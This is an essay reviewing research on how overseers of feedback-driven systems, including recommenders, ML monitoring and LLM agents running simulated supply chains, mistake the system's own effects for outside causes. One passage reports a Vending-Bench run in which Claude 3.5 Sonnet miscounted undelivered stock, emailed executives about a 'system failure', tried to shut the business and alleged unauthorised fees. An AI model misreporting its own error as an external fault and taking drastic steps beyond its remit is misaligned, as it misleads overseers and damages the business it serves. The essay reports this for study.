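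Large samples and narrow error bars also offer little protection. In Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023), students apply a standard method to 10,000 measurements from a closed loop. The resulting estimate has low stated uncertainty but includes a peak that the real system does not have. According to the worked solution, the feedback causes this peak, which could have misled an engineer who didn't already know the answer.

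### Habit or recommendation?

The promotions example would lead an overseer to blame the system for bad days that the weather caused, which is internal misattribution. A loop that amplifies changes can leave room for the opposite mistake. Gustavsson and colleagues give an example with a simple controller that translates easily into the terms of a recommender. Let y(t) be the viewing of cooking videos on day t, above its normal level, and u(t) the extra cooking videos that the system recommends in response:

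y(t) = h·y(t−1) + b·u(t−1) + e(t)

u(t) = c·y(t)

Here h is the fraction of an increase that carries over to the next day through users' own habits, b is the effect of each extra recommendation, and e(t) is a new outside shock. Substituting the second equation into the first gives h + b·c as the total fraction that carries over. Overseers can work out this sum from the records, but not h and b·c separately.

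Suppose c = 0.5 and nine-tenths of any increase survives. Users may have strong habits and the recommendations do nothing (h = 0.9, b = 0), or the habits may be weak and the recommendations sustain most of the increase (h = 0.4, b = 1). Both accounts fit the data equally well, even though the overseer knows c exactly. An overseer who believes that people have simply taken to cooking will find nothing in the data to contradict that belief.

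Changing the rule would show which account is right. If the platform cut c to 0.1, nine-tenths of an increase would remain under the first account, but only half under the second. Gustavsson and colleagues recommend switching between controllers in this way. AI companies change their ranking rules often, so their old logs may already contain useful comparisons. But these comparisons are valid only if users' habits stayed the same when the rule changed, which is doubtful if the company changed it because users were behaving differently.

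With simple, noise-free feedback, an overseer cannot in general test whether their data are good enough. Gustavsson and colleagues show this by constructing other systems that would have produced the same relation between inputs and outputs.

Ordinary data can sometimes be useful, however. Enqvist's *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems* describes when a method that judges models by their short-term forecasts will find the right answer despite feedback. The inputs must vary enough, for instance because the operators keep changing the target. The model must also be flexible enough to describe both the process and the disturbances. The second condition is awkward for an overseer trying to find out whether an outside disturbance caused a change, because it requires a good model of how such disturbances behave.

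*Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) finds that fitting a model of a linear system from a known external input avoids the need for an accurate model of the disturbances. But in nonlinear systems, which surely include most recommenders and markets, the method it analyses reduces bias in the fitted model without removing it.

Overseers can more easily learn from ordinary records that a feedback loop exists. National Instruments' *Closed-Loop Systems Model Estimation Methods* recommends estimating how the output responds to the input and checking for a response at negative lags, where the output seems to react before the input changes. A significant response at these lags implies that the input depends on earlier output. On the video platform, this test would show that the system reacts to its viewers, but not how strongly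 the viewers react to the system.

### Models that change their own data

Machine-learning researchers study a similar problem called performative prediction, a term that Fybish and Susnjak credit to Perdomo and colleagues. In their notation, a function D, called the distribution map, takes a model's parameters θ to D(θ), the distribution of data that results from deploying that model. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D(θ) is the same for every θ.

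In a simple example, θ is a forecast of how many minutes of cooking videos the average user will watch in a day. The platform offers videos according to the forecast, and users watch 10 + 0.5θ minutes. The first forecast is 10. Users watch 15 minutes, so the retrained model forecasts 15. They then watch 17.5 minutes, then 18.75, and the forecast approaches 20 as retraining continues.

Once demand levels off at 20 minutes, the forecast is correct on average and retraining doesn't change it. Researchers call such a model performatively stable, meaning that it is the best fit to the data it produces. Half of the 20 minutes is a response to the forecast, but the overseer has seen demand double and level off while the forecasts became steadily more accurate, which looks much like a model learning about a new fashion.

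An accurate prediction can be self-fulfilling and harmful. Fybish and Susnjak describe a hospital model that predicts which patients will die. A high prediction may lead the clinical team to replace life-saving treatment with supportive care, and when the patient then dies, the records show the prediction as correct. *Analysis of hidden feedback loops in continuous machine learning systems* (Khritankov, 2021) demonstrates a hidden loop in a system that predicts house prices. Drawing on Khritankov's work, Fybish and Susnjak note that a loop's effects may become visible only after the model has been in use for some time. By then, the overseer may well be looking for a recent change to explain them.

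Retraining does not always lead to a stable forecast. If people watched 10 + 1.2θ minutes when the forecast was θ, successive forecasts would go from 10 to 22, 36 and 54, and keep growing until something outside the equation, such as the length of the day, stopped them.

The mixed model of Lee and Zrnic adds outside change to this picture. For round t it reads:

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t)·D(θ) + α_t·P_t

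Here P_t is the external part of the data and α_t is its share. If half the viewers ignore the forecasts and always average 10 minutes, while the other half respond to them and average 10 + 1.2θ, then average viewing is 10 + 0.6θ. The forecasts settle at 25 instead of growing without limit.

Lee and Zrnic prove a general version of this. Repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the part of the data that responds to the model doesn't respond too strongly. A larger outside share makes this condition easier to meet. In the small example, the responsive share multiplied by the strength of the response has to be less than 1. The theorem also needs some technical assumptions, mainly that the loss function has a single, well-defined minimum. If the response is too strong, retraining may still converge, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

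Outside change can also prevent settling. If P_t keeps moving, so does the stable model. Each retrained model fits the previous round's data, so it stays close to the stable model only if the outside world changes slowly.

Lee and Zrnic also ran a simulation based on credit records of 30,000 people. Some simulated borrowers adjusted their details to improve their scores, and others did not. When the second group's characteristics changed randomly each round, repeated retraining worked better if that group's share shrank quickly, but when those characteristics stayed the same, it worked better if the group's share remained large. An overseer whose model never stabilises therefore can't infer from this alone whether the feedback loop is too strong or outside conditions are changing too much.

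Lee and Zrnic take α_t as given. An overseer could not estimate it from ordinary records without further assumptions, because the mixture model places no restriction on how P_t moves. Setting α_t = 1 and letting P_t equal the observed data will fit any record perfectly. The rise from 10 to 20 minutes could come from a loop with no outside change, or from a fashion that the model had no part in. An overseer can rule out the fashion only by making an assumption about how outside demand behaves or by varying the model on purpose. Lee and Zrnic suggest varying the model in order to find the best one, rather than a merely stable one, by deploying two slightly different versions to two halves of the population and comparing the results.

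### What a drift alarm detects

Most drift alarms compare recent data with older data. As *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* explains, one common detector, DDM, tracks a model's error rate and issues a warning when the rate crosses statistical thresholds. Another, ADWIN, keeps a window of recent data and tests whether the averages of its older and newer parts differ. Such detectors mainly show when the data changed, and little about where or how. They can also go off when nothing has changed, merely because of where the windows begin and end.

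An alarm of this kind might well go off when viewing in the forecasting example first rises from 10 to 15 minutes, but it would respond the same way to a real fashion that added five minutes. Once viewing settles at 20 minutes, the alarm stays silent, although the model still causes half of the viewing. If the engineers have set the alarm to trigger retraining automatically, each alarm moves the forecast one step further through the feedback loop.

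*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* proposes to classify drift by its cause. It represents the data as a network of variables, each depending on others, and distinguishes five kinds of change:

- a change in a variable at the start of the network (exogenous drift)
- a change in how one variable depends on others (endogenous drift)
- a change of that sort in the outcome itself (target drift)
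- a change in a variable that influences both an input and the outcome (confounder drift)
- the appearance or disappearance of a link (structural drift)

"Exogenous" and "endogenous" here refer to places in the network, not to the outside and inside of a deployed system. If a hospital's triage model changed which patients arrived, the resulting shift would probably count as exogenous drift, even though the model caused it. There is no separate category for a model's effect on its own data.

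The classification can still narrow down what happened. In simulated data, target drift changed the relation between inputs and outcomes but not the inputs themselves. Confounder drift changed the inputs much as exogenous drift did. No single measure distinguished all the kinds of drift, so an overseer who watches only accuracy will confuse some of them.

But the simulations had known causes, and *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* warns that observations alone may not identify the cause, even when the patterns are distinct. Suppose sicker patients are more likely to receive a treatment and less likely to recover. If patients become sicker overall, the relation between treatment and recovery may change even though the treatment works as well as before. If nobody has recorded how sick the patients were, no amount of such data will establish that the treatment still works. The paper suggests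 using data from interventions, or instrumental variables, which affect the outcome only through the cause under study, and the coin toss on the video platform is both an intervention and an instrumental variable.

### Why overseers might still get it right, or err the other way

This theory concerns what someone could correctly infer from a system's records. It shows that overseers could be misled, but not that they are. An overseer may know that a loop exists, distrust the regression and run an experiment. Many overseers also have information that the equations leave out, such as the date of a software release or a competitor's failure on the same day.

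The theory also does not imply that errors will generally favour external causes. When two accounts fit the records equally well, the overseer chooses between them based on prior beliefs. Sterman's players began with an open-loop picture. Some AI overseers may do the same, because classical work on changing data typically treats the changes as external, as Lee and Zrnic point out. An overseer who had just released a risky new model might instead favour an internal cause.

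The metal caster is at least a real case of professionals misreading their own control loop. They mistook the controller's behaviour for the metal's, and discovered this only when the new controller failed. But Goodwin and colleagues don't say what the company originally thought was disturbing the metal level, so the case can't be counted as an external misattribution.

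## Experiments and interviews with users and operators of AI systems

Researchers have asked ordinary users of AI systems, and the engineers who run them, what they blame when a system's behaviour changes. Ideally, these questions concern a system whose real behaviour the researchers can check. Researchers have also put language models in charge of simulated businesses, where the models' messages sometimes include reasons for their decisions.

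### Facebook users whose friends seemed to go quiet

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, about the algorithm that chooses which of their friends' posts they see. They first asked each participant whether a public post by an imaginary friend, Sarah, would appear in their feed. Twenty-five of the 40 didn't know that Facebook filtered anything, and thought the post would certainly appear. These participants attributed missing a friend's post to scrolling too quickly or visiting too rarely.

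The researchers then showed participants two columns, one with everything their friends had posted over a week or less and one with the posts Facebook had put in their feed. Eleven of the 25 found that they had been wrong about particular friends. Seven had assumed these friends didn't post. A few thought the friends had left Facebook, and one of them had attributed a friend's silence to family troubles. Some had thought a friend was choosing not to share things with them because they weren't close.

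This nearly meets all three requirements for external misattribution. The columns showed that the friends had posted and that the filter had left the posts out. The participants had no obvious reason to make excuses, and many were astonished. But they described their earlier beliefs about their friends only after they had seen the answer, whereas Sterman's players drew their waves of demand before they saw it. Eslami and colleagues don't report how many participants thought a friend had excluded them, although they write in their summary that this happened often.

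The participants who blamed their own scrolling held themselves responsible for what the system had done. This is the opposite of the mistake made by Sterman's players, who blamed outsiders for the effects of their own actions. The participants may have been partly right, since a post could be in the feed but too far down for them to reach.

There was probably a feedback loop here too. Most of the participants who knew about the filter had noticed that visiting a friend's page or liking their posts brought more posts from that friend. If they were right, a user who reacts to a friend a little less will see fewer of the friend's posts and so have less to react to. The friend will then seem to be posting less, even though they post as often as before.

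People didn't learn that the filter existed just by using Facebook for a long time. Participants who knew about it had not been on Facebook noticeably longer than the others and did not have more friends. They did use it more actively, visiting 27 times a day on average, compared with 7 for the others. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group knew about the filter, and they mentioned that Facebook showed them how many people each post had reached. They may have learned about the filter from those figures, or curious people may be more likely to run pages.

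Anyone responsible for a recommender knows that it filters, so the figure of 25 out of 40 can't be used to estimate how many overseers mistake system-generated behaviour for external causes. It may not be a good estimate for Facebook users today either, more than ten years later.

### People who did not notice an algorithm's influence

An overseer's own judgement can become part of a feedback loop with an AI system. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) briefly showed 50 people sets of 12 faces and asked whether each set looked more happy or more sad on average. Half of the sets were sad, but people answered "sad" 53 per cent of the time. A neural network trained on their answers classified 65 per cent of new sets as sad, because it used the slight bias in the noisy data to improve its predictions.

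Fifty new participants then judged more sets, seeing the network's answer to each one after giving their own. Before seeing any of the network's answers, they called about 50 per cent of the sets sad. By the last block of trials, they called 61 per cent sad in their first answers. When people replaced the network in the middle of the chain, the final group's bias did not measurably increase.

Another experiment tested whether people notice this kind of influence. 120 participants estimated what percentage of a cloud of moving dots was travelling to the right, working for 30 rounds with each of three algorithms. One was always correct, one overestimated by about 25 points, and one was erratic but right on average. Participants gave their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's, so they couldn't copy it. Even so, working with the overestimating algorithm raised their average overestimate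 from 0.6 to 2.7 points.

Participants in Glickman and Sharot's study rated the accurate algorithm's influence on them well above the biased one's, although the two had influenced them equally by the researchers' measures. This comparison needs some care because it compares a rise in bias with a fall in error. A drift of two points on a scale of 100 would also be hard for anyone to notice in themselves.

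People can be unaware of an influence without attributing its effects to something else. A participant in the first experiment might have thought that the later faces really were sadder, which would have been a small external misattribution. The researchers asked about the algorithm's influence but not about other explanations like this.

The result matters most for overseers who judge a system's output by eye, such as reviewers who check a sample of an AI moderator's decisions. If their standards drift towards the system's, they will agree with it more often. They could then report that the system has improved, or that the cases have become easier, when the main change is in their own standards.

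### How engineers trace a shift to its source

For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) held seven focus groups with 37 people who work on machine learning systems, mostly data scientists and engineers. The participants came from banking, financial and industrial technology, and online retail. Each group discussed real incidents, explaining how a problem had surfaced, how they had investigated it and what they had found.

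The groups mostly described looking for something broken. In six of the seven, the main kind of failure was bad data, such as a table that hadn't updated or a column that arrived empty. One team found after a few months that a faulty filter had been discarding a quarter of its data. Another spent two weeks tracing a rise in false alarms to a changed data intake setting.

When a shift in the dashboard figures didn't look like a fault, engineers asked colleagues who knew the business whether a marketing campaign, a trend or a supply disruption could explain it. The engineers could easily detect such shifts but found them hard to interpret. "Tricky thing is, they naturally go up or down," one said of the figures.

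One team saw its predictions shift in every group of customers, with more false alarms in some groups and more missed cases in others. It correctly took this as an early sign of an internal fault; the cause was an outage in a system it depended on. A national holiday, by contrast, would probably have affected customers in only one country.

Engineers who work this way can miss a feedback loop, because nothing has failed and a search for faults finds nothing. The change in the data is also real, since people are clicking on more cooking videos. An engineer who has ruled out every fault and then looks for an outside cause will often find a plausible one, because there is nearly always a holiday or a campaign to point to. External misattribution could therefore happen by elimination, without any particular tendency to blame outsiders. This is an inference from how the engineers described their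 work, and the study does not report a case of it.

Engineers know that their systems affect what they measure. Three groups pointed out that acting on a prediction hides what would have happened otherwise. In two groups, teams kept a control group, for which the model made predictions but nobody acted on them. Two other groups said that regulation or the consequences of mistakes ruled this out. The teams used their control groups to check whether the model helped, but Leest and colleagues don't describe anyone using one to find out why a figure had changed.

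One engineer described a system prolonging the effects of an outside event. A temporary event would get into the training data, the retrained model would adapt to it, and performance would then fall because the event was over. This explanation includes both the event and the retraining as causes, which shows that at least some engineers consider their own retraining a possible source of problems. The example isn't quite a feedback loop, because the model need not have influenced the data it learned from.

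The study's method may have made feedback loops harder to bring up. The researchers gave each group a poster with three boxes for the outside world and three for parts of the system, but none for the system's effects on the outside world. The boxes came from an earlier literature review. The poster had room for anything that didn't fit, and teams talked so much about the results of their systems' actions that the researchers later proposed a new category for those results. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025), a separate proposal for diagramming causes, lists the system's own actions as a possible source of a shift, alongside bugs and changes in user behaviour.

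Large organisations add a difficulty because some teams' models feed other teams' models, with business rules in between that yet another team maintains. "There are rules here, everywhere," one participant complained. When a shift starts in another team's model within the same company, the team it affects may be unable to see where it began, like the factory player in the beer game who has seen only the distributor's orders.

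The focus groups can't show how often engineers identify the cause correctly. The researchers heard the engineers' own diagnoses and didn't compare them with tickets or logs, and engineers talking in front of colleagues may prefer to recall the problems they solved.

In a direct test, engineers would try to explain a change whose cause the experimenter already knows. The experimenter could simulate a video platform twice, once with a real fashion for cooking that increases views of cooking videos and once with a recommendation feedback loop that produces a similar increase. Engineers would get the dashboards, logs and release notes from one version. Scoring should count misattribution in either direction and give full marks to anyone who correctly says that the records are not enough to identify the cause and proposes an experiment that would identify it.

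### Language models running a supply chain

An AI agent can also be the overseer, and several research teams have had language models play the beer game. Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026) tested four recent models in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*. In each run, four copies of one model managed a retailer, a wholesaler, an importer and an overseas factory for 40 simulated days. Customer orders were random, as in Croson and Donohue's game, and every agent knew their range. Each agent also saw its own stock and how much it had on order every day.

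In some runs, all four agents received a warning on day 11 that a typhoon had a 50 per cent chance of closing the importer's port. An update on day 15 raised the chance to 70 per cent or lowered it to 30. Any closure lasted from day 17 to day 19. The researchers ran each chain with and without the warnings, facing the same customers, to work out how much the agents' reaction to the warnings cost. The table compares that cost with each model's treatment of its supply line, measured on Sterman's scale, on which his players averaged 34 per cent.

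| Model | Share of supply line counted | Extra cost in normal weather, compared with a simple rule | Average cost added by the warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 69–90% | 4% | 17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 47–80% | 16% | 26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52–84% | 44% | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27% at most | 77% | 169 |

The ranges cover the four positions in the chain. The last column is in the game's units of cost, and the simple rule's cost is about 593 per run. With only ten sets of customers, the first two figures in that column could be due to chance. At two positions, Sonnet ordered more when it already had more on the way, which is worse than ignoring the supply line.

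Three of the models therefore handled pending deliveries better than Sterman's players had. In normal weather, all four models' orders varied less on average than the customers' orders, so there was no bullwhip effect to explain.

Older models did less well. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran the game with DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, using the same customer demand. These models gave too little weight to the supply line in every condition, and their orders varied more the closer the position was to the factory. Putting a stronger model in just one of the three upstream positions lowered that position's costs but raised those of the whole chain, so an overseer who watched only that position would have seen an improvement.

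In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replayed one game 30 times with identical customer orders, so only the agents' decisions differed between runs. Chains run by GPT-5 mini cost 3,927 on average, but the worst run cost 8,644. A manager who saw only that run, without the other 29 for comparison, could easily suspect that the customers had done something unusual.

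To test whether random noise in the models' answers explained these differences, Long and colleagues repeated the experiment with the smaller model Qwen-3 4B, sampling each decision 10 or 100 times and using the most common answer. The runs still differed widely. The researchers conclude that the models lacked a sound ordering policy and made systematic errors, such as overreacting to backlogs or neglecting beer on order.

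All this is evidence of how well the models controlled their stock, not of how they explained what happened.

### What the agents blamed

In *Vending-Bench* (2025), language models run a simulated vending-machine business. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the model treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, so its attempts to restock the machine failed. It then searched for emergency contacts and emailed an "Executive Team" about a critical system failure. Later it gave notice that the business was closing "due to complete system failure", then complained of unauthorised fees.

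The supplies were still on their way, and the only error was in the model's bookkeeping. The model also acted on its explanation by trying to close the business. This appears to be a case of an AI overseer wrongly blaming an external cause. But it is a single run of a now-old model, presented because it went so badly, and "system failure" is vague enough to cover almost anything. The agent counted goods on order as already delivered, which is nearly the opposite of the mistake in the beer game. It also made a simple error about dates, with no feedback loop to misread.

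A similar mishap in a newer simulation, *AutoVend* (2026), ended more calmly. Kimi K3 was running a network of vending machines, and on day 170 it tried to restock seven sites while an order was still in transit. The warehouse held 4,701 items but not enough of the products requested, so the simulation rejected all 49 parts of the plan. The agent sensibly ended the day and waited for the delivery.

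In another run, the same model bought an identical bundle of 21 products six times in about a month, although some of the products had recorded no sales in that time. It ordered 80 more units of one product when the warehouse already held 2,158. This is another example of poor control, and the published account doesn't include the agent's explanation. *AutoVend* presents both episodes as illustrations and doesn't estimate how common such behaviour is.

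The typhoon experiment by Joo and colleagues may be the best material for studying blame. They had every agent write a one-sentence reason with each order, then counted how many reasons during the warning period mentioned the typhoon or the port. All of the reasons from Opus and Sonnet did. But mentioning a typhoon is not a mistake when one may be coming, and they did not check whether the agents blamed it for trouble that their own orders had caused.

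When the port closed after a day-15 update that the storm was heading for it, the backlog of the importer run by Sonnet was about three times as large as in the same closure without warnings. The wholesaler, run by another copy of Sonnet, had responded to the warnings by ordering more, which drained the importer's stock. The importer would have been mostly wrong to blame the storm for the whole shortage. It would have been fairer to blame the wholesaler, although the importer couldn't see why the wholesaler was ordering so much.

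The researchers have published every reply, including more than 6,000 from Sonnet, so anyone can count how often each explanation appears. These explanations are limited evidence, because the reason a model gives for an order may not describe what produced it. The prompts did avoid one problem by never naming the beer game. Language models have presumably read many accounts of it, and a model that recognised it could repeat the standard lesson about delays and over-ordering without diagnosing anything.

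## Recommender and search systems: user demand or the system's own effect

Researchers have used data from Amazon, Netflix, Facebook, X and a large Chinese video platform to try to measure how much recommender systems cause the behaviour that operators interpret as user demand. Their results differ widely, partly because they counted different things.

### How clicks mislead a model about preference

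Suppose users like cooking and sports videos equally and click on one in ten of each. A platform shows 10,000 videos a day, and by chance 60 per cent of the first day's are about cooking. Each night, the system divides the next day's videos between the subjects in proportion to the square of each subject's clicks, which favours the subject with more clicks.

| Day | Cooking videos shown | Cooking clicks | Sports videos shown | Sports clicks |
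|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 | 600 | 4,000 | 400 |
| 2 | 6,923 | 692 | 3,077 | 308 |
| 3 | 8,351 | 835 | 1,649 | 165 |
| 4 | 9,624 | 962 | 376 | 38 |
| 5 | 9,985 | 998 | 15 | 2 |

By day 5, people who like both subjects equally appear to prefer cooking by 998 clicks to 2. If the system had assigned places in proportion to clicks rather than to their squares, the split would have stayed at 60 to 40, and the first day's chance result would have looked like a stable preference.

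Dividing clicks by showings would reveal the mistake here, because the rate is one in ten for both subjects throughout. But on a real platform, the system also chooses who sees what. If the 15 sports videos on day 5 went to the keenest fans, who clicked on half of them, the click rate for sports would be five times its true average. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) describes how the options usually shown beside an item also distort its estimated appeal. A decent video that always appears beside popular ones will get fewer clicks than it would beside unpopular ones. Models that treat each click as a choice between the items on display can reduce this bias.

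Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, gave an early demonstration of the effects of recommendation over many rounds. They simulated 100 users whose tastes never changed. In each round, ten new items appeared, and each user picked one based on its appeal and its rank. The tenth-ranked item had to look about six times as appealing as the top item to be picked over it.

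The researchers then measured how much similar users' choices overlapped, compared with the overlap under an ideal recommender that knew everyone's tastes. When they trained each system only once, users' choices became slightly too alike and then recovered. When they retrained it every round, the choices kept growing more alike, but users did not like what they chose any better. This happened with all four realistic methods they tried, including a simple popularity ranking.

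An overseer reading those logs would think that the public's interests were converging, even though nobody's tastes had changed. Engineers often test a new model on clicks that they held back from training, but this might not help. Chaney and colleagues point out that such tests favour models resembling the one that produced the clicks. They advise companies to at least record what the system was recommending at the time of each click.

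*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 1,021 Amazon shoppers and 366 listeners on the music site Last.fm to simulate users, varying how often they took a recommendation instead of choosing for themselves. By the end, users who followed recommendations more often tended to have more varied histories, but everyone's choices had become less varied over time. An analyst could therefore report that recommendations broaden people's tastes or that tastes are narrowing, depending on which comparison they made.

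It isn't clear that the recommender caused the narrowing. Variety declined over time whether the simulated users followed recommendations more or less often, although this did affect how much variety there was. When they chose for themselves, they mostly picked items that were already popular or that they had chosen before, which would probably have narrowed their range even without recommendations.

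### A sleep reminder that kept people up

Live platforms provide better evidence than simulations of what a loop does in practice. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a campaign on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers it was late and they should go to bed. The platform raised these videos' ranking scores for a random tenth of its users between 1 and 5 a.m. from 29 April to 6 May 2022. The boost stopped for each user once a reminder had appeared in their feed. A typical user receives about 400 videos a day, so the campaign changed very little of what anyone saw.

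Late-night use that week was 14.75 per cent higher in the boosted group than in the control group, and total use was 2.18 per cent higher, even though only 18 per cent of the boosted group received a reminder. Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender was showing some users less celebrity content than they wanted. Because it rarely showed them any, it got few clicks that could have corrected the mistake. The reminders produced those clicks, the system learned from them, and the feed became more engaging. If this is right, the feedback loop had kept real demand from showing up in the click data. Partly for this reason, De Pasquale and colleagues recommend showing people more varied content when the system is unsure what they like.

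The randomisation shows that the campaign caused the extra use. The evidence that it did so by retraining the recommender is less direct. Recommendations shifted after the campaign, and the categories that gained most were generally those that celebrity fans already tended to receive. Live-stream viewing, which the video recommender doesn't control, did not change, so the extra use was probably not just due to users liking the app more. But users also became more likely to watch recommended videos in almost every category, and the researchers can't fully rule out a general rise in enthusiasm.

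The details fit their explanation only loosely. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of recommendations going to games rose by 3.9 per cent of its usual level, while the share going to celebrity entertainment rose by only 0.6 per cent. People who stay up later may also want different videos at that hour, which would change the mix even if nothing new was discovered about their tastes.

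If the platform had boosted the reminders for everyone, its staff would have had no control group. Because the campaign ran over China's May Day holiday, they could have concluded that people on holiday stay up late watching videos. Luo and colleagues don't report that anyone thought so, and their study is evidence only about what caused the change.

### How much would have happened anyway

Overseers can also overestimate a recommender's effect. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (Sharma, Hofman and Watts, 2015) examined the Amazon visits of 2.1 million people who had agreed to share their browsing through Microsoft's Bing toolbar. About 30 per cent of product views came from clicks on recommendations, but a shopper who looks at winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat might have searched for a hat anyway.

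To find out how often this happens, the researchers looked for products that received a burst of visitors while direct visits to the products recommended beside them stayed fairly steady. Suppose a novel normally gets 100 visits a day, which lead to 12 clicks on recommended books. A television programme then brings 1,000 extra visitors, who make 30 extra clicks. Nobody is searching for the other books more than usual, so the recommendations probably caused those 30 clicks, a rate of 3 per 100 visits. At that rate, recommendations cause only 3 of the 12 clicks on an ordinary day, and the readers who made the other 9 would have reached the books some other way.

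The figures for the novel are invented, but they match the study's results. Across more than 4,000 bursts, recommendations caused clicks at a rate of about 3 per cent, which implies that at least 75 per cent of the usual clicks would have happened anyway. Applying this to all recommendation traffic reduces the recommender's share of Amazon's product views from 30 per cent to about 8 per cent. A manager who credited the recommender with the full 30 per cent would be making an internal misattribution that overstates the system's effect.

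The estimate covers only the list headed "Customers who bought this also bought", which was the same for every visitor. The sample over-represented popular products and e-books. Requiring steady demand for the recommended products also tended to select dull ones, which lowers the estimate. The method detects only a link's same-day effect. If last year's recommendations gave a shopper a taste for these novels, the method would still count this year's clicks as ones that would have happened anyway.

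Netflix is a useful comparison because its recommendations are personal and some of the researchers worked there. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, modelled the choices of two million American users among about 7,000 films and shows. People to whom Netflix recommends a title are much more likely to watch it than the average person who gets no such recommendation. The researchers divided that gap into three parts:

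- 51.3 per cent came from the viewers' existing inclination to watch that title
- 6.8 per cent came from the effect that a recommendation would have on anyone
- 41.9 per cent came from the extra effect it had on the people Netflix had picked

So the recommender caused nearly half of the gap. But the same model predicts that random recommendations would reduce total viewing by only 16 per cent, since people would find other things to watch. Estimates of how much Netflix viewing the recommender causes could therefore differ greatly depending on whether they measure viewing of particular titles or viewing overall.

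In one test, Netflix randomly changed how prominently it recommended different kinds of title, and the model's predictions of what people would switch to correlated strongly (0.86) with what they did. But the model estimates people's tastes from their viewing history, which earlier recommendations helped to shape, so some of the 51.3 per cent may be an effect of those recommendations.

Feedback loops do not always favour hits. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports a Netflix experiment in which better recommendations led users to watch more, rely more on the system's suggestions, and shift their viewing away from the biggest titles. Some of those titles' popularity had apparently arisen because the old recommender failed to find people something they liked better.

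### Switching a feed off, and switching it on

Switching off a feed algorithm might show what effect it had been having on users. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports an experiment run during the 2020 American election. Academics working with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, gave some consenting users a feed with the newest posts first for three months. According to the research team's summary, NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), participants with the usual feed spent 73 per cent more time on the platforms than the average American user. Those with the chronological feed spent 37 per cent more than the average user, which is about a fifth less time than the group with the usual feed.

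On Facebook, the chronological feed also contained 15 per cent more political content and 69 per cent more content from untrustworthy sources, but 43 per cent fewer uvicil posts. Critics who blamed Facebook's ranking for the untrustworthy content in these users' feeds would therefore have been mistaken, at least if the alternative was a chronological feed. Participants' political attitudes did not measurably change.

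In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid nearly 5,000 American users of X to use either its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. It also moved their policy priorities and their views on the war in Ukraine in a conservative direction by slightly more than a tenth of a standard deviation. Among people who had been using the algorithm, switching it off had no detectable effect on these attitudes.

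According to the researchers, the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and people kept following them after it was switched off. X's chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, so it still reflected the algorithm's earlier effects. An overseer who switched the algorithm off and saw no change might conclude that it had never mattered. The list of accounts would look like the user's own choice, and in a sense it was. Pagan and colleagues would call this a loop that changes people, unlike the loop in Chaney's simulations, which changed only what people clicked on.

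The difference between the two groups may have another cause. Only 24 per cent of participants, about 1,200 people, had been using the chronological feed. They had opted out of X's default, so they may have been unusual in other ways. Several of the estimated effects are only just distinguishable from zero. But the earlier explanation would also account for Meta's result, because Meta's participants had been using its algorithms before the experiment began.

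Experiments like these change the feeds of a few thousand people, while everyone else keeps posting for the usual audience. If an algorithm encourages politicians to write angrier posts, those posts will appear in both kinds of feed, so comparing the two groups will not reveal the algorithm's effect on what politicians write.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used the number of people searching for certain terms to estimate how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like illness. Official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) usually arrived two weeks late. To build the model, Google's engineers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 past CDC figures and chose the 45 that matched best.

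The first version of Google Flu Trends missed the 2009 swine flu outbreak, which came outside the normal season, and Google revised the system. From August 2011, the revised version overestimated flu in 100 of the next 108 weeks. By early 2013, its estimates were about twice the CDC's, according to Live Science's *Data Fail! How Google Flu Trends Fell Way Short*.

Google's engineers blamed heavy news coverage of a bad flu season, which they said had led healthy people to search for information about flu. In the autumn of 2013, they changed the model to discount such spikes in searches.

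David Lazer and colleagues argued in 2014 that Google's search service was a more likely cause. Google had announced in June 2011 that it was suggesting additional searches, so someone looking up flu might be shown a search for flu treatments. In February 2012, it announced that it was offering possible diagnoses for searches about symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Both changes could increase flu-related searches without anybody falling ill. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, closely tracked the model's errors. Google based its suggestions largely on other people's searches, so popular searches would also tend to become more popular.

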